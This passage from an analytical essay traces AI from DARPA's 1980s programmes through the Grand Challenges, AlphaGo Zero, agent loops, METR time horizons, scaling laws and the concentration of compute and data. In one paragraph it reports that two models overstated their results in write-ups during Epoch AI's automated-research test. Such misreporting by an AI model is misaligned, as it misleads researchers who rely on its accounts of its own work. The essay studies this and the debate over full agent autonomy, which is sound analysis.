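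DARPA got the pilot's associate into a simulator but never into a working cockpit. In March 1988 it needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, according to the Good Science Project, whose account of the three applications draws partly on Roland and Shiman. Its five expert systems at first gave the pilot conflicting advice, so the engineers gave all five a shared model of what the pilot was trying to do. A driverless vehicle doesn't have this problem, because it has no human partner whose intentions it must guess.

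The battle management project did best. Developers installed a trial version near the operations room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed it the same data as the operations room, and naval officers told them what to change. By 1987, some planning tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes.

The three projects differ in too many ways to show what autonomy itself contributed. The vehicle had the most autonomy and failed, while the navy's project left decisions to people and succeeded. But the pilot's associate also left decisions to a person, and it failed. The vehicle faced the hardest technical problem, and the army, unlike the navy, hadn't asked for anything.

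The programme cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude that it produced useful components but never connected them into the intelligent machines that DARPA had promised. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic replied that calling the programme a failure would be misleading. He argued that there was no agreed way to measure such a mixture of research and development, and that new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. His caution was reasonable. Carnegie Mellon University had built a cheaper research vehicle under the same programme and kept improving it after the cancellation. In 2005, vehicles from Pittsburgh, the university's home city, came second and third in a race across the Nevada desert.

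### The Grand Challenges

DARPA organised that race. In 2000 Congress had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) gives this goal as a reason for offering a prize. Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which people would still drive from a distance, but DARPA chose to aim for vehicles with no driver at all.

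| | March 2004 | October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1 million | $2 million |
| Course | 142 miles | 132 miles |
| Finishers | None | Five, four of them within the 10-hour limit |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 132 miles at an average of 19.1 mph |

The best vehicle of 2004, also from Pittsburgh, left the road on a mountain bend and got stuck. Others drove into a wall or a fence, and one flipped at its first sharp turn. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 2005 in just under seven hours. On average, it drove about twice as fast as the Autonomous Land Vehicle had on a good road, but only about half as fast as DARPA had planned in 1983. Stanley's developers gave much of the credit to machine learning, which they had used before and during the race. Sebastian Thrun, who led them, later started Google's self-driving car project, now the company Waymo.

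The rules required "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times", so any help with the driving would have disqualified a team. People still supervised the vehicles closely. According to DARPA (2006), the teams received the exact route two hours before the start. A crew followed each vehicle and could stop it by radio. The slowest finisher was about 80 miles into the route when the sun set, and officials stopped it for the crew's safety before letting it continue.

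### Learning without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) was autonomous in a different sense because, unlike AlphaGo, it learned without any record of human play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* gives two reasons for this approach. Data from human experts is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and it may also limit how good a program can become.

The researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and a neural network whose connections had random strengths. For any position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. The program used these estimates to search ahead, which usually led to better moves than the network alone would have chosen. It played whole games against itself using this search. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the moves the search had favoured and to the actual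 winner. The improved network then made later searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

Stanley had to drive itself on a road it had never seen, where a mistake could wreck it. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without harm as it improved at Go without a teacher. Its method depends on a perfect simulation of the task and an indisputable result. Go provides both, but they are not available for scouting a battlefield.

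### How current agents work

Today's agents draw on both kinds of autonomy. They are built around language models, which learn first from text that people wrote and then, increasingly, by practising on tasks with checkable answers. What makes such a model an agent is a loop:

1. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line.
2. It plans the work and writes out the next action.
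3. An ordinary program carries out that action and returns the result, for example an error message.
4. The model checks the result against the goal and then continues, changes the plan or stops.

An agent that repairs software might read a bug report, edit a file, run the tests, find that two fail and edit the file again. In 1983, DARPA described almost the same loop for battle management: generate options, evaluate them, carry out the preferred one, monitor the result and repeat. The main difference is that DARPA expected a naval commander to choose the option. In a current agent, the same model usually plans the work and judges whether it has succeeded, so a mistake about what the task requires can pass every check.

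METR's "time horizon" measures how much work such an agent can finish alone. METR introduced it in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

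Here *t* is the time people needed for the task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour and β is 0.6, the agent will succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times longer in a year.

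A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long an agent can run unsupervised. The agent may finish much sooner. The figure also describes tasks with checkable answers and a success rate of one half, which few employers would accept from an unsupervised worker. Still, the trend is strong evidence that machines can do increasingly long tasks without help.

### Machines that do AI research

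AI companies now apply the old argument about labour to their own staff. Skilled people's time may be the main limit on the speed of AI research, and OpenAI's first goal, an automated AI researcher, would remove that limit.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on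 what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Epoch AI tested something closer to independent research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected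 both results.

These findings are compatible, because researchers can work much faster if machines write the code and run the experiments, even if people still supply the ideas and decide which results to believe. METR's estimate is therefore evidence of acceleration but weak evidence about autonomy. Epoch's test provides direct evidence about autonomy, but it covers one invention and a few models, and at the current pace such results can go out of date within months.

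### Levels of autonomy and the case against the highest

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy. Its four authors, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, divide AI agents into five levels but note that researchers have not agreed on where the boundaries lie.

| Level | What the AI model controls | What people control |
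|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | The whole program |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which ready-made tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools can do |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, by the authors' account |

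Mitchell and colleagues collected writing about agents from companies, surveys and researchers, and sorted the benefits and risks it described under fourteen values, such as privacy and efficiency. For some values, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. A more autonomous agent can save its user more time, for instance, but its mistakes can take longer to find and fix. They concluded that more autonomy means more risk to safety, security and privacy.

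Mitchell and colleagues' case for stopping short of the fifth level is clearest for security. At the first four levels, developers write all the code that the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes and runs its own code and can open a route that nobody thought to block. The researchers also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy that would justify giving up such checks.

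According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy say it could help researchers understand human intelligence or make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI as well.

A stronger objection is that the levels don't match danger very well. The paper warns that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it, but an agent could do that with only a ready-made payment tool, and having such a tool puts it at the third level. An agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer, where a person reviews the result, could do far less harm. The levels also don't measure supervision. A driverless car that cannot write new code falls below the top level even though nobody is driving it.

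Keeping people in charge can also be risky. In his contribution to the article by Brachman et al., Thrun writes that self-driving cars promise to save a million lives a year. That figure may be optimistic, but any such saving depends on taking the driving away from people. DARPA pointed out in 1983 that missile defence may leave no time for a person to decide. The false alarm of 1980 is a good counterexample, because there was time to check it and an automatic response would have been a catastrophe.

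The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit has become hard to defend. Agents that write and run their own code now finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, and companies pay for that ability. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, they would object to a coding agent that can change its own limits but not to one in a sealed environment. The replies above do little to weaken this narrower position. Developers could still automate a great deal of work, provided that people set the limits and can stop the machine, as DARPA's crews could in the desert.

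## How did computing power and data come to be held by so few?

DARPA chose who did American AI research as well as what they worked on. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing work from 1962 to 1964, when it was called ARPA, believed in funding "people, not projects". *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field that draws on 45 interviews, describes a $2.2 million grant that ARPA made to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, worth more than $20 million in 2023 money. Much of the grant went to Marvin Minsky. For the next three decades, leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two to three million dollars a year with few conditions.

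Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who pioneered expert systems, recalled in 1989 that there had been an "in" group and an "out" group. Students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were in, which he called "very political". He also remembered meetings at which 20 or 30 ARPA-funded researchers helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. When researchers later had to show that their work had military uses, their justifications were so feeble that agency staff replaced them with their own. Feigenbaum was an insider who thought the meetings were "terrific", so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how closed the group was.

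A few universities therefore had a large share of the money for AI, and of the influence over it, long before anyone trained a large model. But that concentration came from DARPA's funding decisions. Researchers in the "out" group lacked grants, and DARPA could change what it funded, as it did in the late 1980s when it began paying for measured progress on set tasks. Today's concentration depends much more on the cost of the machines.

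### The case for more power and more data

The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 attributed slow progress to a shortage of good programs rather than to weak machines. In 1976 Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, took the opposite view in his essay *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He compared computers with nerve tissue and concluded that the machines of the day were millions of times too weak to match people. He likened computing power to aircraft engine power, arguing that below a certain level nothing will fly, however clever the design, and that well above it flying becomes easy.

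In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made a similar case for data, arguing that a simple statistical model with a huge amount of text usually does better than an elaborate model with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced further than other language tasks because people already transcribe and translate for their own purposes, so researchers could collect examples without paying anyone to make them. Google had published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text for anyone to use, but few organisations other than a search company could have produced them.

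The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. Sutton described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first build their own knowledge into a program. This helps immediately and satisfies the researchers, but progress eventually stalls. Then a general method that can use far more computation, either search or learning, overtakes it. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat computing power as fixed overvalue built-in knowledge, he argued, because much more power will be available a few years later.

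The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had designed the structure of the networks Sutton admired. Image-recognition networks, for instance, have a layout that helps them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and that layout is a form of human knowledge. He also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper as quickly as it had.

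Neither the essay nor the reply explains why computing power became concentrated. If chips get cheaper, universities benefit too, and a poor laboratory could run today's large experiment in a few years. Sutton's argument implies an advantage for rich laboratories only if the leading developers increase their spending much faster than prices fall.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured how much extra computing power reduces a model's *loss*, which describes how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of such probabilities for all the words in the sample. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives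 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. In practice models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. When they had plenty of text and chose the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a simple formula:

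L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C₀* is a constant that depends on details such as how the model splits up text. The small exponent means that returns diminish quickly:

- Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.
- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

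These returns were predictable, though they look poor. A company could train small models, extend the trend in their results and estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, within the designs they tested, the shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, made only a few per cent of difference at a given size. A bigger budget was therefore a more reliable way to improve a model than a clever layout.

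The formula summarized experiments rather than stating a law of nature, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that the slope can differ from one range to another. Kaplan and colleagues' accompanying advice, to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, soon proved wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the study of more than 400 models that led to Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

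| With ten times the compute | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Chinchilla, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model larger by | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Use more training text by | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found errors of up to 15% in the parameter counts behind the study, but the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter held despite them.

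Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up much of a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the disagreement to unfinished training runs. Pearce and Song tested different training schedules and found that they hardly mattered, whereas changing which parameters were counted moved the result almost exactly from one study's answer to the other's. They used only models with fewer than five million parameters to explain a mistake that, by their account, had wasted vast amounts of compute.

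The revised formula also has a floor, *E*, for the part of language that no model can predict:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-fitted these constants and put *E*, the floor on the loss, at about 1.82. If a developer divides its compute well between model size and training text, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power of −0.178. Starting from a loss of 2.50, which is 0.68 above the floor, ten times the compute reduces the loss to about 2.27, a cut of 9%, and a hundred times reduces it to about 2.12. Under the 2020 formula, a million times the compute would halve the loss to 1.25, but no amount of compute would do so under the revised formula, because 1.25 is below the floor.

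### OpenAI's loss figures of November 2026

For several years the leading companies kept their results secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code, partly to encourage shared safety limits. The figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reductions that look small can evidently accompany very large gains in ability. The floor of 1.82 doesn't apply to these figures because it is for a different collection of text.

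Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. A scaling law alone would predict that progress slows unless compute grows ever faster. But a forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then got the delayed improvements all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits that explanation. It also means that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

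On the 2020 formula, cutting loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much it used because, as Raschka points out, its chart plots loss against time, not compute. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from more chips and how much from better methods. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits.

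### The growth of training compute

OpenAI's May 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first showed how fast leading AI developers were increasing their use of compute. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, trained on two GPUs for five or six days. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used about 300,000 times as much compute. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months.

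Doubling every 3.4 months for 62 months gives about 18.2 doublings, or roughly 300,000-fold growth. Doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, gives only 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth. (OpenAI's original text, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), rounded slightly differently and gave 12-fold.) Chips improving at that pace would explain very little of the increase. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 1959 to 2012, the doubling time had been about two years, and the AI winters had barely affected it.

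Later estimates of the growth rate are lower. Epoch AI found that compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, and later recommended an estimate of 4 to 5 times a year. On 2 December 2026 Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, put the rate since 2010 at about 4.3 times a year.

| Estimate | Growth in a year | Growth in 62 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for 2012 to 2017 | 11.5 times | 300,000 times |
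| Epoch AI, for 2010 to 2022 | 4 times | 1,300 times |
| Our World in Data, since 2010 | 4.3 times | 1,900 times |
| Doubling every 18 months, for comparison | 1.6 times | 11 times |

Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of models. OpenAI deliberately picked results that used a lot of compute for their time, while Epoch's list includes many models that did not. Even the slower rate is far faster than the improvement in chips, and it has lasted much longer than the five years OpenAI studied. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate so far, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

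In 2018 OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, which a well-funded university department could at least have considered spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

This growth will also strain the supply of chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If the largest training runs keep growing by a factor of more than 4 a year, they will take up a rising share of the world's AI chips.

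### Who holds compute in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share consisted of chips Google had designed itself. These figures measure who owns the compute, and measuring who uses it gives different results.

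OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from these companies and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware the five largest developers used, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
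| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for the first four overlap, so their order is uncertain. Renting also makes some AI companies depend on others. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, and SpaceX rents capacity to both. The supplier doesn't choose what its customer trains, but it can decide whether to renew the contract. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 the company used roughly half of it to serve customers rather than for research and training.

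Computing power is even more concentrated by country. In July 2026, China had only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to Epoch AI data reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

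Even the richest companies now borrow to keep up. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Lenders and investors are counting on future profits, so the current distribution of compute could change quickly if those profits don't arrive.

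### Universities and firms

Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed described a "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They counted 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the 50 highest-ranked universities had increased their presence at AI conferences after 2012, while the presence of lower-ranked universities had declined. The firms published alone or worked mainly with the elite universities. This pattern is consistent with compute having become a barrier, but the study did not measure access to chips. Elite universities also have other advantages, such as closer ties to the firms.

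*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson, reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. It also reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted notable models rather than only the largest, and attributed nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry. In Our World in Data's December 2026 figures, the seven models with the most training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

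*Trends in AI Supercomputers* shows the same shift in who owns the machines. Companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the direction is clear. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that "bigger-is-better" AI suits the companies that already control compute, data and talent. In an update to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI had already advised governments to consider more funding for academic research because some kinds of AI work were becoming so expensive.

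### Data

Unlike compute, the most useful text for training was free for years. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on 20.3 million web documents that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. They kept only links with a score of at least three, a sign that other users had found them worthwhile, so Reddit's users had in effect sorted the training data without pay. Anyone with a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, could have made a similar collection, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages.

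The web has become less open to AI crawlers. A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but they can ignore the request. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 websites for *Consent in Crisis* (2024) and found that, in a single year, new restrictions had covered about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used public collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

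Site owners had good reasons to restrict crawlers, since AI companies were using their work without payment and sometimes overloading their servers. But the restrictions affect newcomers more than established developers, who already have copies of the older pages. They can also apply to academic and non-profit crawlers that publishers weren't worried about.

Developers can pay for access instead. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for the kind of material researchers had used for free a few years earlier. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, announced that May, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. These sums are small compared with spending $10 billion a quarter on compute, but few universities could afford them. If licences become compulsory, they may protect writers but also concentrate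 AI development.

User data is even harder for a competitor to obtain. Meta announced in 2025 that it would train its models on the public posts of adults in the European Union. OpenAI has around a billion users and can learn from their conversations in its consumer products unless they opt out. These conversations show what people ask for and where the model fails, and web crawlers can't collect them. This advantage grows as a product becomes more popular, unlike the advantage of holding a stock of old web pages.

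Some data remains widely shared, such as the public database that AlphaFold learned from. Systems can also generate their own data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing games against itself. Language models now also practise on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, which reduces their need for human text, but generating and checking the practice answers takes a great deal of compute.

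### Evidence of wider access

AI of a given ability quickly gets cheaper to run. The *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. Training also takes less compute as methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Chinchilla, for example, beat much larger models that cost more to run.

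Important ideas can still come from small budgets. OpenAI's 2018 analysis listed several, including the transformer. The main experiment in the transformer paper used roughly 1/900 of the compute of Google's translation system from the year before the paper. Google researchers ran the experiment, but many universities could have afforded it.

More efficient methods don't necessarily close the gap, though, because the leaders can use them too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculated how much compute a developer saves by following Chinchilla's advice instead of the 2020 advice. For very large training runs, the saving follows a power law in the size of the run. The two recommendations diverge as compute budgets grow, so the correction most helped the developers with the most chips.

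New firms have also entered the field. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it had compared. Anthropic's success suggests that the incumbents of 2020 had not locked everyone else out. But it took large investments from Amazon and Google, and a company trying to repeat its rise would now need far more money to enter the field.

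Open-weight models are the clearest exception to concentration. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them without permission. The best ones in late 2026 come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed models. One of those companies, DeepSeek, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million in rented computing time. The figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments but was far below what most observers had expected.

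A hospital or university that downloads an open-weight model gains independence from the developer, which can't withdraw the model or read what its users type. But the download doesn't include the compute or, usually, the data needed to train a successor, so everyone still depends on a few companies for the next model, and those companies can decide to stop publishing.

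## Did competition and autonomy cause the concentration of compute?

Siddarth and colleagues trace this dependence on a few companies to the way researchers judge AI systems. If researchers count only what a system does by itself, laboratories gain by putting more resources into the system and involving fewer people, and a small team ends up directing a very large amount of capital.

Researchers often do judge systems this way. DARPA disqualified teams from its desert race for any help with the driving, but did not penalise them for using a more expensive vehicle. It is harder to explain why the pursuit of autonomy would reduce the number of people involved. Siddarth and colleagues write that the claim to autonomy is clearer with "fewer people involved in creating the systems", but autonomy depends on whether people help a machine while it runs, so a car designed by a thousand engineers can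 still be driverless. They also criticise the "myth" of autonomy for hiding a great deal of human labour. If so, many people work on these systems but only a few make the decisions, and the desire for autonomy doesn't explain why.

The timing also counts against this explanation. AI researchers had been trying to beat human champions since the 1950s, and by 1966 DARPA wanted automatons. But OpenAI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs didn't start growing much faster than chips improved until around 2012. Aims that had hardly changed in fifty years can't explain that by themselves, so something else must have made it worthwhile to spend so much on compute.

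### The comparison with Soviet planning

The paper compares OpenAI to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, partly because a $1 billion investment divided among 150 employees is about $6.7 million each. That is a lot, but managers of large investment funds direct far more per person, and nobody attributes this to a wish for autonomous machines. Microsoft also decided for itself whether to invest, whereas Gosplan planned for a whole economy.

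Siddarth and colleagues make a better argument about knowledge. Soviet planners could not see or act on all the details they needed, so in practice local people made many of the decisions. They argue that centralised systems unable to take in such local information pursue narrow targets too far, and give the example of giant cities where nobody wants to live. They then rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise of "universal central planning".

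The comparison with Soviet central planning partly fits, because a small number of people at OpenAI choose how to train a model that around a billion people use, and they can't know most of those people's circumstances. But unlike a Soviet factory, which could not switch to another planning agency, OpenAI's customers can switch to Anthropic, Google or an open-weight model.

The comparison is about the harm concentration does, not its cause. The paper mentions absolute monarchy and Robespierre's rule alongside Soviet planning. None of these regimes needed autonomous machines to concentrate power, which, if anything, suggests looking for other causes.

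### DARPA's turn to measured tasks

Koch and Peterson propose a different cause, a change in how the field measured success. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the DARPA managers who introduced the change. They also used archives, such as Edward Feigenbaum's papers at Stanford, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

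The change began in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most of the funding stopped. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not been given before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

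His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first competition in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words most probably produced a given series of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The following year, DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively.

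Wayne had little choice about the format. According to Church's tribute to him, *Emerging trends* (2017), America would not have funded any other sort of programme in the field at the time. Researchers disliked the loss of freedom, and one compared it to being back in first grade.

Researchers used shared tests before DARPA did. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, begins in the early 1960s at Bell Labs, where two researchers collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. One of them, Highleyman, offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage. The data proved useful at once, because it showed that a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy was only 19.6% accurate on these characters. Raji and colleagues give Fred Jelinek of IBM as much credit as Wayne for the framework of the 1980s. But DARPA had the money and authority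 to make shared tests normal practice, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out.

At first, benchmarks spread AI research more widely. Wayne's 1991 note *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* lists ten funded groups working on spoken language, including several companies, and AT&T took part in the tests voluntarily. This was much more open than the "in" group Feigenbaum remembered. *More than Marketing?* (2024) also says the shared tasks lowered barriers to entry by giving newcomers a clear goal.

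The Netflix Prize of 2006 was even more open. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, and released 100 million customer ratings. About 40,000 teams formed, some made up of hobbyists. The winning system of 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy, which was all the contest scored, did not justify the engineering work.

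### How accuracy came to depend on compute

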